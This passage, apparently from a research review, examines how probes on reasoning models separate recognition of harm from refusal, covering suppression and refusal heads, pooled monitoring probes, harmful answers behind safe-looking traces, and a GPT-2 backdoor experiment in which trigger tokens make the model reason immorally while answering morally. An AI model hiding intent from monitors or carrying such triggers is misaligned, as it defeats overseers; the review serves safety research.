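The meaning of the plateau is uncertain, but evidence from other studies makes it plausible that it reflects recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse. Cao and colleagues found that a harmfulness signal can survive training that makes a model comply. In R1-Llama-8B, one of the models with a cliff, Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts where whether the model would comply was often settled after the first sentence of the trace. It would be odd for the model to keep intending to refuse for hundreds of tokens after its compliance had become almost certain.

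But this is not conclusive, because the suppression heads may be responding to something in the first sentence. That sentence could then determine the outcome, even though the refusal signal stays high until the heads act at the end. Yamaguchi and colleagues also chose prompts where different traces led to different outcomes, and these prompts may not be typical of the requests Yin and colleagues used.

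*When Thinking Backfires* comes closer to a direct test because Yan and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately in Qwen3-4B. They computed the harm direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. They computed the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests the model refused with harmful requests it fulfilled, so the difference between harmful and harmless topics could not produce the result.

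With reasoning on, harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable at every layer and token position examined, but refused and fulfilled requests overlapped within the trace. If the models whose refusal drops at the end of reasoning work the same way, a probe that mixes harm with refusal would read high in the middle of the trace mostly because of harm. For most of the trace, these failures would then be action failures, in which the model recognizes the harm but doesn't act on it.

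Yan and colleagues averaged the scores over many tokens of each trace, which could hide a brief refusal signal, and they tested the refusal direction on only 120 requests. Their model also belongs to a different family from the two DeepSeek models whose heads Yin and colleagues ablated. Even if the plateau represents harm, the harmfulness signal may fall along with refusal at the cliff, or refusal may fall alone. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a harmfulness probe trained at the closing tokens on both refused and fulfilled requests.

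### Heads that support refusal

Qwen3 models can also run without reasoning. In this mode, the template supplies an empty reasoning block and the model answers right after it. Yan and colleagues found that refused and fulfilled requests did become separable in this mode, especially in later layers at the tokens inside the empty block. So this region of the template carries a clear refusal signal when there is no trace, even though Yin and colleagues saw refusal collapse there after a long trace.

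Yan and colleagues compared the two modes to find the attention heads involved. For each head, they identified the input token that received the most attention as the model generated its first token. With reasoning on, this was often the word "assistant" in the template. With reasoning off, some heads, which they call refusal attention heads, attended most to the empty block instead. The most influential of these are in the lower layers, whereas the suppression heads that Yin and colleagues identified are in deeper layers.

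With reasoning off, removing the refusal attention heads lowered the refusal readings at the empty block more than removing the same number of random heads did. This comparison supports a causal role for the heads, and the experiment that removed suppression heads had no such control. However, the results shown are probe readings, which don't measure how many more harmful requests the model would help with.

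The experiment shows that some heads use an empty reasoning block in a way that favors refusal. It doesn't quite show that they support refusal by attending less to the reasoning trace, as the paper's abstract says. With reasoning on, the first generated token comes before the model has written any of its trace, and with reasoning off, the trace is empty, so neither condition measures attention to a written trace. Showing that the heads attend less to a trace that argues for helping would require measuring their attention at the closing tokens of a full trace and comparing refusals with compliances.

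After fine-tuning on the math problems in GSM8K, the heads still attended to the empty block, but the refusal signal there was much weaker. Among the heads that most often moved their attention to the block, the share of requests on which they did so fell by only 0.8 percent. The average refusal reading at a token in the block fell by 44 percent in the later layers, from 0.336 to 0.188, and harmful answers became 8.7 percentage points more common.

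## Why studies disagree about the signal, and what their methods can show

Published studies disagree about whether the signal is lost at the first token of the reasoning trace, in the middle, or at the end. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because three of the studies tested R1-Llama-8B and each found a different curve. When Yang and colleagues projected the model's hidden states onto refusal vectors, the reading fell at the first generated token. Ri and colleagues found that refusals and compliances were clearly separated at that token but little separated in the middle. Yin and colleagues' refusal probe gave high readings until the closing tokens. The three studies used different prompts and also measured different things.

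Two more studies also report curves. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how early in a trace a probe can predict whether the answer will be safe. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, looked for bad intent in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The table compares these two studies with the main studies discussed so far and with *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*.

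| Study | What the labels separate | Position | Layers | Models | Shape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | Ends of the request and template | Deeper layers | Fine-tuned versions of eight chat models | Steady at the request, weaker at the template |
| Yan and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests; separately, refused and fulfilled harmful requests | Tokens of the trace, averaged | Several | Qwen3-4B | Harm separable in the trace, refusal not |
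| Yong and Bach | "Unsafe" and "safe" verdicts dictated by a system prompt | Last token of each sentence | All | s1.1-7B | Falls at excuses |
| Yang and colleagues | No labels; the effect of ablating a chat model's refusal heads | Each token | Average of all | Three R1 distilled models | Falls at the first generated token |
| Ri and colleagues | Eventual refusal and compliance | 100 points in the trace | Last | Nine reasoning models | High, low, high |
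| Chan and colleagues | Safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests | Last token of each sentence | Last | s1.1 and R1 distilled models | Prediction improves steadily |
| Yin and colleagues | Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones | Fitted at the last closing token, then used everywhere | Last | Ten reasoning models | High until the end, then a sharp fall in some models |
| *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* | Harmful and safe conversations or answers | All tokens so far | Many | Seven reasoning models | Prediction improves as the trace grows |
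| Ramjee | Immoral and moral reasoning, induced by training | Each of six vectors | The vectors themselves | GPT-2 | Detection gets worse |

The measures closest to recognition use labels that describe the request, as in the studies by Cao and Yan and their colleagues, and in these the signal mostly persists during reasoning. The losses at the first token, in the middle and at the end all appear in measures of refusal, or of refusal mixed with harm. The studies therefore disagree mostly about how the model acts. The main evidence that recognition itself weakens during reasoning is Yong and Bach's curve, but its labels may partly capture whether the model is going to write "unsafe".

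### How one set of hidden states gives three curves

In the made-up numbers below, the harmfulness signal stays at 3 for every harmful request, and the model refuses half of the requests.

| Point | Harmfulness | Refusal signal, if it will refuse | Refusal signal, if it will help | Variance within groups | Average refusal signal | J | Harmfulness + refusal, if it will help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
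| Last prompt token | 3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| First token of the trace | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Middle of the trace | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 3.8 |
| Closing tokens | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The average refusal signal halves at the first token of the trace, much as it does in Yang and colleagues' curve. J, the squared distance between the two groups divided by their variance, is high, then low, then high again, as Ri and colleagues found. A probe that responds to both harmfulness and refusal stays fairly high until the closing tokens and then collapses, like Yin and colleagues' refusal score. Recognition may change in a real model, but none of these three curves would establish that, because all three appear in this example even though recognition never changes.

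Probes built from the same labels can measure different things. Cao and colleagues point out that subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones gives what other researchers call the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and the refusal direction at the end of the template. After training that weakened refusal, only the refusal direction became much worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

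### Readings that remember earlier tokens

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to predict harmful answers from the hidden states of the prompt and trace. They tested R1-Llama-8B, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models. In 3 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the written trace looked safe but the answer was harmful.

The researchers compared three ways of reading the model's hidden states. A last-token probe uses only the current token's hidden state. Average pooling uses the mean of the hidden states so far. Cumulative max pooling passes each hidden state through a small network that produces 256 features, keeps the highest value each feature has reached so far, and computes a score from those maxima.

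Suppose there are only two features, alarm and reassurance, and the score is alarm minus half of reassurance.

| Token | Alarm | Reassurance | Score, this token only | Score, running average | Score, running maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

At the second token the alarm has gone, but the score from the maxima is still 3. It falls at the third token only because reassurance reaches a new high. A fading signal never lowers this score, so a high score at the end of a trace may reflect a peak thousands of tokens earlier. This makes max pooling useful for monitoring, where one warning sign may be enough, but a high score is poor evidence that a signal persists. Average pooling has a milder form of this problem. If a signal is present only in the first 100 tokens of a 1,000-token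 trace, a tenth of it remains in the average at the end.

A fall in the max-pooled score is more informative, because new content must have counted against a harmful answer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found such a fall around the start of the trace when the model went on to give safe answers, some of them refusals. Someone who treated the score as a measure of recognition could conclude that a model stops recognizing harm in cases where it goes on to refuse.

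On a scale from 0 to 1, single-token readings changed by an average of 0.26 between neighboring tokens, so a single reading is weak evidence. On the test prompts of WildGuardMix, AUROC averaged 0.925 with max pooling, 0.913 with average pooling and 0.720 with the last token alone, across seven models and four kinds of training data. The table shows the results for each kind of training data.

| Training data | Last token | Average pooling | Max pooling |
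|---|---|---|---|
| Responses from a dataset, placed in a template | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Prompts and responses from a dataset, placed in a template | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| The same kind of data in the model's chat format | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The model's own traces, labelled by its answers | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Training the probe on the model's own traces narrowed the gap between last-token and average-pooled readings from 31 points to 10. Much of the weakness of single-token readings therefore comes from fitting the probe on unfamiliar text, not from a lack of information at the last token.

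Average pooling and the last token give the fairest comparison because both use the same kind of classifier, while the max-pooled probe is a separate and much larger network with 46 to 86 million parameters. The submitted version of the paper reported near-chance results for average pooling because of a rounding error. The classifier subtracts two numbers in the thousands that differ by about 1, but the number format could represent only values 8 to 16 apart at that size, so rounding can make a signal appear absent.

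The choice of layer affects the result too. In a comparison of single layers in a 32-layer model, AUROC was 0.62 at the first layer, 0.95 at the fourteenth and 0.88 at the last. Ri et al., Chan et al. and Yin et al. all read the last layer, so they may miss information that is clearer in earlier layers.

A detector can have a high AUROC for harmful answers without any information about what the model will do. Suppose a test has 50 harmless and 50 harmful requests, and the model helps with 10 of the harmful ones. A detector that only detects harmful requests ranks those 10 above the 50 harmless requests and ties them with the 40 refused ones. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (50 + 20)/90, or 0.78. WildGuardMix contains harmless and harmful requests, so some of the reported success probably comes from detecting harmful requests.

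Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a classifier on the shape of each curve, using features such as its slope, peaks and final value. This helped most where the original probe was weak. On Aegis, another safety dataset, the max-pooled probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.31, so it tended to rank safe answers above harmful ones. A classifier trained on the shapes of the same probe's Aegis curves reached 0.93. The level of a curve can therefore mislead on new data even when its changes remain informative. For harmful answers, the most useful features mainly described where the curve settled.

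### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

Chan and colleagues used a probe to predict whether the model would give a safe or unsafe answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, had the model answer from the shortened trace, and labelled each answer. All the requests were harmful, so the probe couldn't succeed by telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

With s1-7B models, the probe's F1 score for safe answers rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the trace. The rise may reflect a stronger signal, but predicting the outcome also gets easier near the end because less reasoning remains that could change it.

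Chan and colleagues also varied how far ahead the probe had to predict. After 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, probes trained for the task could predict the answer 50 sentences later with an F1 score of 50 to 60. After at most five sentences, the score for distant predictions was 35 to 40. A probe trained on answers that came immediately after the hidden state did better than probes trained separately for each distance. Chan and colleagues infer that later reasoning mostly elaborates on a decision made early. Cleaner labels could also help explain the result, because an answer given immediately depends more closely on the current hidden state than one given 50 sentences later.

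The probe also outperformed monitors that read the text. For s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, its F1 score was 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano and 27 for guessing in proportion to the share of safe answers. On a smaller test, the probe outperformed seven computer science graduate students. Those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, they said they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace.

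The probe's advantage is less consistent when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For R1-Llama-8B, a text classifier that checked each paragraph scored 61 and the probe scored 54. For R1-Qwen-7B, the two were about equal. In these models, the written trace may contain nearly as much information about the outcome as the last layer's hidden states. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden states could correlate with the answer without helping to cause it.

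### Bad intent in a model that reasons in vectors

Ramjee trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, to reason by feeding its hidden states back into itself. The model produced six vectors before answering questions about social situations. Ramjee also trained it to respond to two trigger tokens, T and O. With T alone, the model learned to reason immorally but still give a moral answer. O had no effect alone, but with both tokens the model usually gave an immoral answer. It answered morally 92 percent of the time with T, 94 percent with O and 12 percent with both.

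At each vector, Ramjee fitted a linear probe to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with O alone. He then tested whether it could separate prompts with T alone from prompts with no trigger. The answers in this second comparison are nearly all moral, so a probe that only predicted the answer would fail. Accuracy fell at every step, from 89 percent at the first vector to 58 percent at the sixth, and AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.651. On the original comparison, where the answers differ, accuracy was still 89 percent at the sixth vector.

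Ramjee suggests that the model plans early and then commits to its plan, which obscures the original intent. He also suggests that later vectors increasingly represent the coming answer, so they become alike when the answers are alike. The method may add to the fall because it trains a new probe at each vector. Later probes can detect the coming answer instead of the intent, since both separate the training examples. The intent could then still be present in a direction that the later probes don't measure.

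The probe's early success may also have a simpler explanation. It could be detecting the trigger token T, which appears in only one group in both the training and the test comparisons. The token's influence might be strongest in the first vector and fade afterwards. Adding a token that looks equally unusual but has no trained effect would help to rule this out. Even without that problem, the experiment used a small model with an artificial backdoor, and it tested for planning something immoral, which is different from recognizing harm in a request.

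### What can mislead a probe, and how to check

A probe may respond to a topic such as weapons or drugs, or to a benchmark's style, instead of to harm. Matched prompts such as those in XSTest control for vocabulary, and requests from unseen sources control for a dataset's style. A test of a refusal probe should compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests it helps with. Even then, the probe may be detecting the topic, because the model may refuse some topics more often than others. Ri and colleagues' text control doesn't rule this out, because it used only the first word of the trace, which is nearly always the same. A classifier given the full text of the request would be a better control.

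The strictest comparison is between traces that start from the same request but end differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues found requests for which R1-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B produce such traces. Since the topic and phrasing of the request are identical, any difference between the hidden states must come from the traces.

**Scores can shift between prompt and reasoning tokens.** Suppose a probe gives harmful requests a score of 2 and harmless ones 0, with a threshold of 1. If all scores drop by 1.5 when reasoning begins, the harmful requests score 0.5 and appear harmless, although the gap is still 2. To control for this, researchers can score harmless requests at the same positions and compare the gap between the groups instead of relying on the harmful requests' scores alone. Yang and colleagues need this check because they calculated their refusal vectors from the tokens of harmful requests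 and then applied them to generated text.

Formatting tokens cause a further problem. Reblitz-Richardson found that hidden states at the formatting token where a model settles on its response vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at tokens with ordinary content. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions overlap considerably. In OLMo-3, directions known to represent moral content overlapped with the other moral directions by only 0.40 to 0.47 at this token, while chance could produce up to 0.56. A low reading there therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Researchers can test whether a method works at that token by using it to look for something the model certainly represents. The closing tokens of a trace are also formatting, so the same check would be useful for the refusal cliff.

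If a signal is in the first number of the hidden state early in the trace and in the second number later, fitting a new probe at each point will detect it both times, while a probe fitted at one point and then frozen will detect it only once. To tell whether a signal has moved or vanished, researchers can fit a probe at every position and test each one at every other position. Chan and colleagues did part of this by applying a probe trained on immediate answers to earlier points. J also uses new group averages at every position, so its recovery at the end of a trace could come from a different feature than its high value at the start.

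Once a model writes "this is illegal" in its trace, a harmfulness probe may respond to that sentence. The basic control is a classifier that reads only the text of the trace. A harder test uses cases where the trace's wording is misleading. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 harmful answers that followed safe-looking traces. Their max-pooled probe caught 38 percent of these harmful answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe ones, so it had information that the traces didn't plainly reveal. The classifier based on the curve's shape caught 42 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

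Some of those cases may be mild or poorly labelled. In one, the trace planned harmless prank calls and the answer suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker. The test also concerns harmful answers, so it doesn't show that the model recognized the request as harmful. To test for recognition, researchers could insert sentences that mention illegality without applying it to the request and see whether the probe's reading changes.

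### What steering and ablation add

A model may fail to use information that a probe can read. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B a task that requires tracking nested brackets. A linear probe recovered the nesting depth with 82 percent accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. A probe could likewise detect a harmfulness signal that the model does not use.

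Steering can show that a direction influences refusal, and ablation can show that the model was relying on that direction, as long as random directions of the same length don't have the same effect. Ablation reveals less about requests the model already helps with, because there is no refusal to remove.

Restoring refusal doesn't show which signal had failed. Suppose the refusal signal equals the harmfulness signal multiplied by the strength of the link between them, and the model refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 1. For a request the model normally refuses, the harmfulness signal is 2, the link strength is 1 and the refusal signal is 2. For two different failures, the table shows the refusal signal after each of three interventions.

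| | Harmfulness | Link | Refusal signal | Add 1 to refusal | Add 4 to harmfulness | Set harmfulness to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition failure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5, refuses | 4.5, refuses | 2, refuses |
| Action failure | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5, refuses | 1.5, refuses | 0.5, complies |

Strengthening the refusal signal repairs both failures because it bypasses harmfulness. Adding a large amount to the harmfulness signal also repairs both, because it can overcome a weak link between harmfulness and refusal. Yang and colleagues' injection of refusal at the first token and Yong and Bach's steering towards perceived harmfulness therefore can't show which failure occurred. Yang and colleagues designed their injection to make up for missing refusal whatever the cause, and trained a small network to set its strength based on the gap between the reasoning model and the chat model.

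Setting harmfulness to its normal value does distinguish the two failures in this example. In practice, this would mean taking the harmfulness signal from a request the model refuses and patching it into a similar request it helps with. If the model then refuses, its failure to recognize harm mattered. If it still complies, an action failure is more likely, provided that the patched direction captures most of what the model uses to judge harm. That condition is hard to meet, since Reblitz-Richardson's harmfulness direction reproduced only a third of the full effect on refusal in OLMo-3.

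The layer also matters for interventions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that patching in content from a harmful request at layer 16 raised the refusal signal, but patching in content from its harmless counterpart had no clear effect. The same kind of harmless patch did lower the signal in earlier layers, so the refusal was probably already fixed by layer 16. The lack of a clear effect there therefore doesn't establish that Llama's refusals are independent of continued evidence of harm.

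A diagnosis also requires measuring both signals in the same trace before any intervention. Yong and Bach, Yan and colleagues, and Reblitz-Richardson have all done this, and *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* measures harmfulness and refusal separately at several points in the output of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model.

Harmfulness and refusal readings can overlap even when they are taken separately. Inside GPT-OSS-20B's trace, the two directions have a cosine of 0.49, so if a hidden state moves by 2 against the refusal direction and doesn't otherwise change, its harmfulness reading falls by about 1. Researchers would have to remove this overlap before concluding that the model's recognition of harm had weakened.
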